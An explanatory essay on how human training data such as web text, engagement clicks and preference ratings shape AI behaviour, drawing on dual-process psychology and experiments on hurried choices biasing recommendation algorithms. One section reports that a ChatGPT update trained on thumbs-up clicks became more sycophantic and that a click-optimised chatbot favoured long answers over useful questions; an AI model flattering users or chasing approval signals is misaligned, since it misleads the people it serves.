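# How the characteristics of human-generated training data shape the behaviour of AI systems

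## The human data that models learn from, and how they learn it

Training data are the records that developers use to set an AI system's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. People produced much of this material by writing web pages, clicking on posts and rating chatbot answers, under very different conditions. An encyclopedia editor may rework a paragraph for weeks, while a reader taps a heart under a post in about a second. A model can learn from the record of either act, but the record usually does not show how much thought went into it. The type of record and the training method determine whether such differences carry over into a model's behaviour and whether training exaggerates them.

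### Text, choices and ratings

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, requires enormous quantities of text. Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. English accounts for nearly half of the archive's additions in a typical month. The archive omits pages that require a login, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out, so it misses a lot of social media.

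Commercial developers rarely publish the mix of data they train on, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining set of 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Web pages make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6%, computer code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. The web portion began as 252.6 billion documents. Automatic filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to about 39 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

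Far more of this web text comes from bloggers and shops than from scholars. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned web crawl of 200 billion tokens by format. Personal blogs supplied 22.9% of the text, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0%, and comment sections and discussion forums 8.3%. Encyclopedia-style articles supplied 3.6% and academic writing 2.7%. These shares are approximate, because the labels come from a small classifier that imitates a large language model and disagreed with the larger model's confident labels about 8% of the time. Nearly all of these people were writing for human readers or search engines, and they had their own reasons for writing well or badly.

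Logged choices, usually called engagement, are a by-product of people doing something else. They include clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Recommendation algorithms, which select and order what a user sees on a platform, learn mainly from these logs. When the social network X released its feed's code in January 2026, the trade publication PPC Land reported that the system ranks everything by the predicted probability that a user will engage with it.

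Chatbot companies also log users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer, a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and correlated with whether people came back. In April 2025 OpenAI added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of ChatGPT. It later judged that this change, combined with others, may have made the model more sycophantic, meaning prone to flattery and undue agreement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users tended to skip the reaction button when a chatbot asked a clarifying question, and to press it at the end of a conversation, when they were saying thanks or goodnight. A model fitted to those clicks favoured long answers over useful questions. The engineers stopped optimising for the clicks directly and kept them as one of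 several scores for ranking candidate answers.

Unlike pretraining text, ratings of model answers, known as preference data, are produced on request. They are used in post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some prompts and ranked the system's answers to others. Two contractors comparing the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time. The datasets were tiny compared with those used in pretraining, with about 13,000 prompts for the written answers and 33,000 for the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their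 contractors and researchers, rather than "human values" in general.

Post-training now includes much synthetic material, such as examples that a model generates from a company's written specification of how the model should behave. Models also stand in for human judges. But according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), human feedback "continues to play a central role".

### How a model learns from them

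Pretraining teaches a model to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the corpus. Suppose 70% of texts continue a given context with A and 30% with B. A model that gives A the probability q and B the probability 1 − q has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. The loss therefore favours reproducing the frequencies in the data, and it has no term for whether A is true. This matters because, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) observes, any realistic corpus contains errors and half-truths.

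Pretraining produces a base model, which *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls a document generator. The term is apt because, given a question, the model may continue with an answer or with five more questions of the kind that would appear on the same web page. Developers now often blur the boundary between pretraining and later training by mixing instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of pretraining, as Ettinger and colleagues did.

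Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote those answers, so they are among the few texts in the process that people wrote specifically for a model to imitate.

Comparing two answers takes less work than writing one. A reward model learns from such comparisons to give answers a score. Developers usually fit it so that the probability of a person choosing answer A over answer B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and if A scores one point higher, about 73% of people would pick it. Each comparison records only which answer won. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a pairwise comparison may hide the intensity of a preference. It may also hide how much thought went into the choice, since the formula treats a choice made after ten minutes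 of checking the same as one made at a glance.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because optimising hard for an imperfect score distorts the model's behaviour. RLHF can make a model much more useful. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. For mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer, developers often skip human preferences at this stage and reward the model for passing the check, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. Either way, reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already sometimes does, so the pretraining text still affects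 the result.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that fine-tuning, RLHF and similar methods all work by changing the distribution of data that the model effectively learns from. They also caution that two models can fit the same data equally well and still behave differently in situations the data did not cover, so knowing the training data is not enough to predict a model's behaviour.

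### An example: forum posts and textbooks

Take a question that many people get wrong. Nine tenths of the passages in a corpus that answer it are forum posts, which are wrong 70% of the time. One tenth are textbooks, which are wrong 10% of the time. A model that cannot tell the two sources apart, and that reproduces the frequencies it saw, will be wrong at the rate

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64,

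or 64% of the time. A model that recognises a textbook-like context, for instance because the prompt is in the style of a chapter exercise, will be wrong only 10% of the time in that context. In forum-like contexts it will be wrong 70% of the time.

Real cues identify the source of a passage less reliably. Suppose that formal notation appears in 90% of the textbook passages and 10% of the forum posts. Because forum posts are much more common, half of all the passages with formal notation come from forums, and a model relying on that cue is wrong 40% of the time when the notation is present and 69% of the time when it is absent. The training data therefore shape both a default, which the model falls back on when the context is uninformative, and behaviours that depend on context. Post-training can change which of these a user sees. If it makes textbook-like answers the usual response to a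 question, the error rate falls even though the model has learned no new facts.

It also matters whether the wrong answers are all the same. If the 64% all repeated one popular myth, a chatbot that always gives its most likely answer would be wrong every time. If the 64% were spread over twenty different mistakes, each with a few per cent, the chatbot would give the correct answer, because 36% would be the largest share.

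In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would put half of its probability on the correct solution. Models with 86 million parameters put 48.8% on it when the errors followed one consistent false rule, and 59.0% when the errors were random. When there were four consistently wrong solutions for every correct one, the model rated the wrong solution as more likely in 90% of comparisons. Correct solutions did somewhat better against one false rule that was constructed differently, which Krestnikov could not explain. His largest models had about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones. Within those limits, frequency matching seems to be a good approximation for shared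 misconceptions, but it slightly underestimates the probability that models give to correct answers when errors are scattered.

Pretraining documents normally carry no label of origin, so, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) argues, a model has to tell sources apart mainly by superficial cues of style. These cues can mislead it, since a confident and well-formatted page may be wrong. But models can learn which sources are reliable when the data give them evidence. In an experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on conflicting descriptions from two invented news sources, along with examples that matched one source more often than the other. The models learned to answer in line with the more reliable source.

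Adding certain labels to training text can speed up learning. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting information such as a page's web address before its text let a 1.6-billion-parameter model match ordinary training with 33% less data. A later study, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), confirmed the benefit for full web addresses but found no noticeable speed-up from labels for quality, topic or format. This may be because a model can already work out topic and format from the text, whereas an address identifies a particular source.

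### What the data say, who made them, and how

The forum posts and the textbooks in the example differ in at least three ways: what they say, who wrote them and how they were written. The textbook authors presumably know more about the subject, and the textbooks went through drafts, editors and perhaps several editions, while many of the posts took a minute to write. The error rates of 70% and 10% are not enough to tell which of these differences is responsible for the gap.

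The content of a text, its author and the process that produced it are separate properties. A doctor and a teenager can both write that antibiotics do not cure a cold, and the doctor can write it from habit between two patients or after an evening reading the research. The same person can also give different answers to the same question in haste and on reflection.

Deliberate production means writing, choosing or rating after consideration, in a way that the person would stand by on reflection. Unreflective production means doing these things quickly or by habit, without considering whether one would stand by the result. The distinction resembles the one between slow and fast thinking in psychology's dual-process theory. Neither term implies that the result is good or bad. People wrote most of those product pages with care, in order to sell something, and an expert's quick answer is often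 right.

The process is the hardest of the three properties to observe. Content is on the page, and a byline or an address sometimes identifies the author, but a web crawl does not record how long anyone spent on a paragraph or whether they checked it. GenLaw, an explanatory resource on generative AI and law, notes that the makers of large datasets cannot know exactly the content, source and context of each item. The format labels of Wettig and colleagues come closest to recording process, because they capture style, intent and venue separately from topic. Topic and format were almost independent in their corpus, with an overlap of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they clustered the pages automatically, the clusters followed topic (0.46) much more than format (0.13), so a developer who sorts text this way will mostly be sorting by topic. Even a format label is a coarse guide to process,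 because "personal blog" covers both an essay revised for a month and a post written in a few minutes.

A language model learns from the text a writer produces, so the way the writer worked can affect the model only through the text's errors, length and wording, and through how many texts of that kind exist. Clicks and ratings carry even less information about the process, often a single bit that records which option the person chose. If Krestnikov's results hold for larger models, carelessness should do less damage when people's mistakes scatter in all directions than when everyone makes the same mistake.

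## What separates deliberate from unreflective data

Deliberate production requires that people consider what they are making and that they would endorse it on reflection. A copywriter may spend a week on an advertisement for a product she would never buy, which meets only the first condition. A passer-by who pulls a child back from the kerb without thinking meets only the second, because they would do the same again.

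Consideration combines several features. In *Automaticity*, a review of research on mental processes that seem to run by themselves, Moors (2016) defines the usual ones separately. A person controls a process when she has a goal about it and that goal causes the outcome she wants. Control includes starting a process on purpose, which is the same as intending it, as well as stopping or changing it. She is conscious of a process when she is aware of what set it off, its result and the step between them. A process is efficient if it needs little attention, and fast if it needs little time. Speed, efficiency and control come in degrees. Because researchers disagree about which of these features make a process automatic, Moors advises them to name the ones they mean whenever they use the word.

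For recorded behaviour, two more features matter, namely what happened to the record later and what its maker would think of it. Someone who calls a text, a click or a rating deliberate may therefore mean any of six things:

- time and effort: the person spent a while on it, or gave it a lot of attention;
- intention: the person set out to produce it;
- awareness: the person knew what prompted it and how;
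- control: the person could have stopped or changed it;
- revision: somebody went back and changed it;
- endorsement: the person would stand by it on reflection.

### Dual-process theory and its critics

Many psychologists have treated most of these features as occurring together. Dual-process theory holds that people think in two ways. Daniel Kahneman's version is the best known, and *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, which compares the theory's many vocabularies, quotes his definitions. System 1 is quick and automatic, takes little effort and gives no sense of voluntary control. System 2 directs attention to effortful work such as complex calculation, and people often experience it as choosing and concentrating.

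*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) describes the kind of experiment that gave rise to such theories. Participants had to decide whether a conclusion followed from two premises, and 71% accepted an invalid argument when its conclusion was believable (some addictive things are not cigarettes), but only 10% accepted one of the same form when its conclusion was absurd (some millionaires are not rich people). Later experiments found that time pressure made people rely more on believability and less on logic. To Evans and Stanovich, this suggests that time pressure cuts short a separate, slower kind of reasoning. If it had merely made the task harder, people should have guessed more, and their answers would have become more random.

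Evans and Stanovich defend a narrower version of dual-process theory than the popular one. Type 1 processes run autonomously and supply a default answer. Type 2 processes may then intervene. These need working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, and they allow the person to reason about hypothetical situations. The other features usually listed, including speed, consciousness and correctness, are only typical correlates. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy that Type 1 thinking causes all errors and Type 2 thinking is always right. They also point out that people can do Type 2 reasoning slowly and carefully or quickly and casually, so a hurried answer may still be reasoned.

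In *The four horsemen of automaticity*, the social psychologist John Bargh (1994) separated awareness, intention, efficiency and control, which need not occur together. For example, a skilled typist intends to type and can stop whenever she likes, but gives almost no attention to the individual keys. Shea and Frith (2016), in *Dual-process theories and consciousness*, likewise treat the distinction between conscious and non-conscious processes as separate from the one between automatic and deliberate processes.

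Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, argued that psychologists should drop the two types. Cars, they point out, are convertibles or hard-tops, manual or automatic, petrol or electric. Each division is real, but nobody concludes that all convertibles are manual and run on petrol. Other critics had pointed out that six yes-or-no features allow 64 combinations, of which a strict two-type theory predicts only two. Evans and Stanovich answer that these critics name no particular theorist who assumed that the features always go together, though they concede that many supporters of the theory have treated them as if they do.

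A group including Evans and Stanovich replied to Melnikoff and Bargh that dual-process theory needs only one feature that separates two types of thinking, whether or not other features correlate with it. In their rejoinder, *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh objected that a defining feature correlated with nothing else yields no predictions. They also quoted papers in which the same critics describe Type 1 thinking as fast, effortless and unconscious, as if these features did occur together.

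Melnikoff and Bargh probably overstate their case in suggesting that the features are completely uncorrelated, since the time-pressure results suggest some link between time and reasoning. But their objection matters a great deal for training data, because developers cannot observe anyone's working memory and have to rely on correlates such as speed or polish. If those correlate only loosely with the other features, a fast click is weak evidence of whether the person intended it or would endorse it. *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, a recent review, finds broad agreement that there are two modes of thinking and continuing dispute over whether their supposed features form coherent systems.

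Experiments also suggest that particular answers depend less on deliberation than was once thought. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews studies in which participants answer twice, first under a deadline, often while memorising something else, and then with as much time as they want. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Most people who gave the right answer at the end had already given it at the start. Reflection rarely corrected a wrong first answer.

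### Five hard cases

The six definitions disagree about quite ordinary examples.

| | Time and effort | Intention and control | Awareness | Revision | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's instant, correct judgement | Little at the time | Yes | Of the answer, often not of the cues | None | Yes |
| Carefully drafted propaganda | Much | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether the writer believes it |
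| Spontaneous kindness | Little | Usually | Partial | None | Yes |
| Edited transcript of speech | Little by the speaker, more by the editor | Split between two people | Split between two people | Of the wording | Only known if the speaker approved it |
| Book revised for years, with unexamined stereotypes | Much | Over the argument, not the stereotypes | Not of the stereotypes | Of whatever the author noticed | Unknown for the stereotypes |

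*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) discusses many quick judgements that rest on long experience. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, and at first could not explain how. Fire commanders usually thought of a single course of action, ran through it mentally and went ahead if it seemed to work. Chess masters recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. These experts did the slow work long before the judgement, so the time they spent on the judgement itself includes almost none of that work.

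A professional's quick judgement is not always skilled. Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how they would perform, but statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. He and Klein conclude that intuition deserves trust when the environment is predictable and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities, and that a feeling of confidence is no guide. These conditions concern the setting and the person's history, so a reader cannot tell from the judgement alone whether they were met.

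Propaganda meets every criterion for deliberate data except, possibly, endorsement. A hired writer who does not believe the message has considered it at length but would not stand by it, so the text is neither fully deliberate nor unreflective. A true believer would stand by it, so their text meets the whole definition. Either text may be written for people who are not thinking hard. Evans and Stanovich call an environment hostile when others work out which simple cues trigger quick responses and arrange those cues to their own advantage, as advertisers and supermarket designers do. Clicks on propaganda that works this way come mostly from habit, even though the text itself was carefully thought out.

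People don't take time to think over a spontaneous kindness, but they endorse it on reflection. Some would even prefer it to be spontaneous. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022), in *Deciding to be authentic*, propose that people favour intuition over deliberation when authenticity matters, because they associate intuition with being authentic. For example, someone who rewrites a message of condolence five times may feel that the first version was the honest one.

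In an edited transcript, the definitions of deliberate and unreflective data apply separately to the speaker and the editor. The speaker gave the opinions at conversational speed, and the editor later removed the false starts and fixed the grammar. The result reads like considered prose, although nobody reconsidered its claims. Polish is therefore evidence that somebody worked on the wording, but only weak evidence that anybody thought carefully about the content.

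The stereotypes in the much-revised book did not necessarily come from the author's automatic thinking, nor its argument from controlled thinking. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* reports that attempts to map implicit and explicit attitudes onto these two kinds of process have not held up. The same sentences could result if the author copied the stereotypes from other books, held them as a considered belief or never noticed them.

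### Careful arguments in habitual words

On Moors's definition, a person controls something by having a goal about it, so a writer can control one feature of a text and not another. For example, a health economist writing a report on hospital staffing might check every figure and rewrite the recommendations four times, but call the surgeon "he" and the nurse "she" throughout because those were the words that came to her. Her argument is deliberate because she intended it, controlled it and would defend it in public. Her choice of pronouns is unreflective because she never had a goal about it, and she might well change them if a colleague pointed them out.

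The reverse also happens. A speechwriter can weigh every syllable of a slogan without ever asking whether it is true.

Pretraining does not separate the two, because it trains the model to predict the economist's pronouns as well as her reasoning. A filter that keeps the report because it is carefully argued keeps the pronouns too. The pronouns may even have more influence than the reasoning, because a thousand staffing reports will make many different arguments but may share the same habits of wording. Krestnikov's small models learned errors much more readily when the errors were consistent. It is therefore safer to call a particular feature of a text deliberate than the whole document.

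### The argument for training on deliberate data

The case for preferring considered behaviour as training data runs as follows:

1. Considered behaviour is closer than unreflective behaviour to what people endorse.
2. Models reproduce the behaviour in their training data.
3. So training on considered behaviour produces models that are closer to what people endorse.

Recommendation algorithms infer what people want from what they choose. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue that this inference can be wrong when people choose without reflection, and they test the argument in an experiment with rushed and unrushed choices. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper gives the example of someone at a breakfast buffet who takes the donut when thinking fast and the banana when thinking slowly. An algorithm trained only on the fast choices will keep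 offering donuts.

#### Is considered behaviour closer to what people endorse?

Agan and colleagues use the word "preferences" for decisions that people make slowly, but they say this is for convenience and acknowledge that there is no definitive way to know someone's true preferences. If endorsing something just meant choosing it slowly, the first premise would be true by definition and would give no reason to favour slow choices. The premise is a substantive claim only if endorsement is measured separately, for instance by whether people still stand by a choice a month later.

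Agan and colleagues allow for prejudice in slow choices as well as fast ones. In their model, the bias against people outside one's own group is b₁ in fast decisions and b₀ in slow ones, with b₁ > b₀ ≥ 0. The premise requires only that slow decisions be less biased than fast ones. They also allow that people may state a preference just to placate whoever is asking. Extra time to think lets people work out what would look good, so a considered answer can be further from their real preference.

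Fast answers are often only modestly less accurate than slow ones. De Neys reports that in one of the largest studies of reasoning errors, preventing people from deliberating lowered their accuracy from 62% to 52%. Psychologists had designed the problems so that the tempting answer was wrong, and the gap may well be smaller on ordinary questions.

A more basic objection is that reflection may produce excuses. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people reason afterwards, mainly to persuade others. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people immediately call it wrong and then look for reasons. They suggest inbreeding or emotional damage, remember that the story rules out both,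 and often end by saying they just know it is wrong. Haidt compares such a person to a lawyer building a case. In related studies of offensive but harmless acts, people's emotional reactions predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did.

If Haidt is right, a carefully written moral essay is often a snap judgement with arguments added. A model trained on such essays would learn the reasons people give in public, which may have had little to do with how they reached their views. Asking people what they endorse on reflection would not solve the problem, since they could rationalise that answer too.

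Haidt presents his model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, and he accepts that reasoning can change a judgement, though he thinks this is less common. He also doesn't recommend following intuition, which he says often leads to bad or even disastrous results in public policy. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, replies that reasoning can interrupt an automatic judgement, and that some automatic judgements may come from earlier reasoning that has become habitual. On that view, a quick moral reaction can resemble the chess master's move. Haidt's objection weakens the premise most for moral and political argument, where people care about the verdict before they start, and less for a repair manual, where a bad rationalisation leaves the machine broken.

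People might be more generous when they decide quickly. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported an experiment in which anonymous players in groups of four could contribute money to a common project. Those who had to decide quickly contributed more than those who had to wait. If this were generally true, a developer who selected data showing considered behaviour might also be selecting more selfish behaviour.

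The finding has not held up well. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in a *Registered Replication Report*, combined 21 preregistered studies. Among participants who kept to the time limits, the only ones counted in the original study, the hurried group contributed 10.37 percentage points more, compared with 15.31 in the original. When the analysis included everyone, time pressure had little or no effect (Medical Xpress, 2017). People who miss a deadline may differ from people who meet it, so excluding them can create groups that differ in more than time pressure. The *Registered Replication Report* concludes that the results are consistent with selection bias and no causal effect. Sorting logged behaviour by speed can introduce the same bias, because quick and slow responses will often come from different people.

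*The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, by Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, pooled 82 experiments with 29,087 participants. It found that intuition had a weak positive effect on cooperation overall, but the effect disappeared when six experiments that had prompted people to rely on emotion were excluded. *Altruism, fast and slow?* covered 22 studies of altruism with more than 12,000 subjects and found an average effect very close to zero. According to De Neys, Rand's own later analysis put the effect at 3.1% more prosocial choices. There is therefore little reason to expect considered data to make a model either less cooperative or kinder.

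The first premise is therefore too general. It is most plausible in the hostile environments that Evans and Stanovich describe, where someone has arranged the cues to exploit quick responses. A social media feed full of posts competing for clicks seems a good example. Deliberation may add nothing when a skilled person has had years of reliable feedback, as the neonatal nurses had.

#### Do models reproduce the behaviour in their training data?

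The second premise is roughly right as a description of pretraining, since the loss rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its corpus. But "behaviour" includes the considering in the first premise, and can only mean the recorded result in the second. A model that has learned from well-checked encyclopedia articles will write in their style, but the checking is not part of the text. Careful data can therefore give a model the style of careful work without its accuracy, and in such cases the model may write a confident paragraph on a subject where its information is poor.

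Recommendation algorithms also differ from the behaviour they are trained on. Agan and colleagues note that an algorithm has no click rate for a new post, so it uses the average for similar posts. If some users avoid some posts by people from another group, the algorithm may rank all posts by that group lower, even for users who never avoided any. For chatbots, post-training is another source of difference.

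#### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion depends on whose endorsement counts. Agan and colleagues apply the argument to recommendation algorithms, where it works best because the person who makes the choices also gets the recommendations. A system closer to what the chooser endorses is therefore closer to what the user endorses. But a contractor who rates chatbot answers is judging on behalf of strangers, and may think carefully and still endorse an answer that those strangers would reject.

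For pretraining text the link is weaker still, because writers wrote for their own purposes and the model's users are other people. Sincere propaganda is a counterexample, since its writers considered it and stand by it, but a model that reproduces it may leave readers worse off. The conclusion follows for text only with an additional premise, such as that people who write carefully are usually better informed or try harder to be accurate. That may well be true of textbooks, but it is doubtful for product pages. Because this premise is about writers and content, a developer can check it without knowing how long anybody spent writing.

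### Applying the definitions to text nobody watched being written

A finished text does not record how much time and effort the writer spent on it, or how aware and in control they were. Knowing the time would not be enough either, because, as De Neys points out, dual-process theory sets no number of seconds above which thinking counts as deliberate, even in a laboratory. Intention is easier to infer, but it rarely distinguishes one document from another, since almost everyone who writes a document means to write it. It is a more useful test for clicks, some of which are accidental.

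Revision sometimes leaves a record. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, software projects keep a history of changes to their code, and academic journals have known procedures for review. A version history can show which features of a text received attention. If the economist's drafts survive, they will show that she changed the recommendations four times and never changed the pronouns. A lack of changes is harder to interpret, because a sentence that stays the same through ten drafts may have been overlooked each time or examined and left alone.

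A developer can also test endorsement, usually by asking people other than the author whether they would stand by a passage. For a system meant to serve the public, these people's opinions may matter more than the author's. But their opinions don't show how the passage was written, and if they answer in a few seconds, their answers are also unreflective data.

Most pages in a web crawl come without earlier drafts or a way to ask the author about them, so researchers can only judge whether a page was written deliberately by the type of text it is. Journal articles, for example, usually go through revision, while forum comments usually do not. This gives a probability for each document, which will be misleading for a forum comment that someone spent an evening writing.

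## Clicks and considered preferences in recommendation algorithms

A choice is something a person does, such as clicking on a video. A preference is what the person wants, which nobody can observe directly. Economists often infer preferences from choices, on the assumption that people choose what they want, and call the results revealed preferences. Most recommendation algorithms rely on the same assumption. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) points out that these algorithms predict clicks, while their designers hope to identify preferences.

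*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl. But the guest may hope the host will move the bowl away, even though they would eat the refill. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably welcome more.

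Careless clicks, like mistakes in text, do less harm when they are random than when a shared habit pushes many people's clicks in the same direction, because an algorithm will learn that habit as if it were a preference.

### A model of hurried clicks

Agan and colleagues study one such habit, favouring people from one's own group. In their model, a post has a utility u for the user, which represents what the user really prefers. The variable g is 1 if the author belongs to another group and 0 if the author belongs to the user's own. The probability of a click is

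1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b·g))),

where b is the strength of the bias, which is larger when people decide quickly.

A post with u = 1 has a 73% chance of a click if a member of the user's own group wrote it. If an outsider wrote it, the chance is 71% when b = 0.1 and 65% when b = 0.4. The user would value all these posts equally, so the gap of 2 or 8 points comes entirely from the bias. An algorithm that ranks posts by click rate will place the outsider's post lower, and lower still if it learned from hurried clicks.

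Because the formula multiplies b by u, bias lowers the chance of a click on an outsider's post only when u is positive. At u = 0, the chance is 50% whoever wrote the post. If the user dislikes the post, with u = −1, a bias of 0.4 raises the chance of a click on an outsider's post from 27% to 35%. This matters little near the top of a feed, where the user presumably likes most of the posts, but it means the formula poorly describes how prejudice affects clicks on posts the user dislikes.

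### The film experiments

To test the model, Agan and colleagues recruited 981 people in the United States and asked them to choose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review and the name of a supposed recommender ("Amanda A. recommends..."). The researchers chose names that signal race and gender and assigned them to films at random, so films with a recommender from a participant's own group were no better on average than the rest. Participants knew they would get a link to watch one of the films they chose.

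The researchers also randomly assigned the participants to two groups. They told one group that they had only five minutes and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the other group that they had plenty of time, 15 minutes, and showed them a clock that counted in minutes.

Hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender shared their race or gender. For unhurried participants, the advantage was 1.4 points. People chose about 18% of the films they saw, so neither figure is trivial. Establishing whether hurry made a difference requires testing the gap between the two figures. The paper's regression table gives this gap as 2.1 points with a standard error of 1.0, which is just significant at the 5% level. However, the table puts the unhurried advantage at 0.9 points, while the paper's text puts it at 1.4. With 1.4, the gap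 would be 1.7 points and would probably not be significant.

Few participants seem to have run out of time. The hurried ones took 3.8 minutes on average and the unhurried ones 5.7, so the clock, which one participant called "kind of scary", may have worked mainly by making people feel rushed.

Agan and colleagues then trained one algorithm on the choices of 70% of the hurried participants and another on the choices of 70% of the unhurried participants. Both were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Their ten inputs included the film's rating, the participant's favourite genre, and the race and gender of participant and recommender. Both algorithms ranked films for the remaining participants. The one trained on hurried choices placed own-group recommendations about 2.7 slots higher than other recommendations, while the one trained on unhurried choices placed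 them about 1 slot higher.

A second experiment included only white men, 753 in all, to make it simpler to define who belonged to whose group. This time the participants' choices showed no detectable bias. The own-group advantage was 0.5 points for hurried participants and 0.8 for unhurried ones, both well within the range of chance. The algorithms still placed own-group recommendations higher, by 3.3 slots after training on hurried choices and 1.9 after unhurried ones.

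### How a small bias becomes a large gap in the ranking

An algorithm that averages and then ranks can show a clear bias even when that bias is hard to find in its training data. Whether someone clicks on a film depends on many things the algorithm has no record of, such as their mood or a half-remembered trailer. The algorithm predicts the average click rate for items with the same recorded features. Averaging removes the unrecorded influences, so the recorded ones, including the recommender's group, account for more of the remaining differences. Ranking then keeps only the order of the predictions, so a tiny difference can move an item many places.

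Suppose, as in the paper's simulation, that own-group posts have an average click rate one percentage point higher than other posts. Other recorded features make click rates vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and unrecorded features with a standard deviation of 5 points. Predicted rates leave out the unrecorded features, but the average difference between the groups is still one point. If we pick one post from each group at random, the own-group post has the higher actual click rate about 56% of the time and the higher predicted rate about 76% of the time. In a list of 42 posts, half from each group, own-group posts would rank about 2 places higher on average if sorted by actual rates, and about 11 places higher if sorted by predicted rates.

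Agan and colleagues also argue that averaging makes a bias easier to detect. With 500 simulated posts, the average p-value (the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real one) falls from 0.12 for the clicks to 0.015 for the predictions. This gain is partly illusory, because an algorithm's predictions reproduce any gap in its training data, including one that arose by luck, but leave out the noise that would show how easily luck could have produced it. Even if users had no bias, a finite sample would usually contain a small gap in one direction or the other, and the algorithm would apply it to every item. A significant gap in the rankings therefore shows that this particular algorithm favours one group, which can harm the people it ranks lower, but it does not show that the people whose choices trained it were biased.

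The second experiment is weaker evidence than the first, in which the choices and the rankings both changed in the direction the model predicts. In the second, hurried choices were, if anything, slightly less biased than unhurried ones, so a larger bias in the choices cannot explain why the algorithm trained on hurried choices favoured own-group films more. Perhaps hurried participants paid less attention to genre, which would give the recommender's group more influence over the ranking. But each algorithm learned from fewer than 300 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

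A third experiment tested how such a ranking affects people's choices. All 757 participants, again white men, were in a hurry. Some saw the films in random order, and the rest saw them as ranked by the algorithm trained on the second experiment's hurried choices. The algorithm placed own-group recommendations 8.3 slots higher, about the same boost it gave films in the viewer's favourite genre. The own-group advantage in choices was about 1 point with the random order, which was not significant, and about 4 points with the algorithm's order. Agan and colleagues call the result a double penalty for films recommended by outsiders, because participants read from the top and usually stopped before the end, which made them less likely to see these films, in addition to any reluctance to choose them.

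In 2025 Agan and colleagues registered two larger versions of the experiment, each with 1,600 white men. The main outcome is the difference between hurried and unhurried choices. One version cuts the time for hurried choices to one minute. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

### Two Facebook algorithms

Agan and colleagues also looked for the effect on Facebook. News Feed, which ranks posts, learns from people's reactions while scrolling. People You May Know suggests new friends, and people presumably think harder about whom to add. In a survey of 300 users, respondents reported deliberating more about adding friends, but only by 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index.

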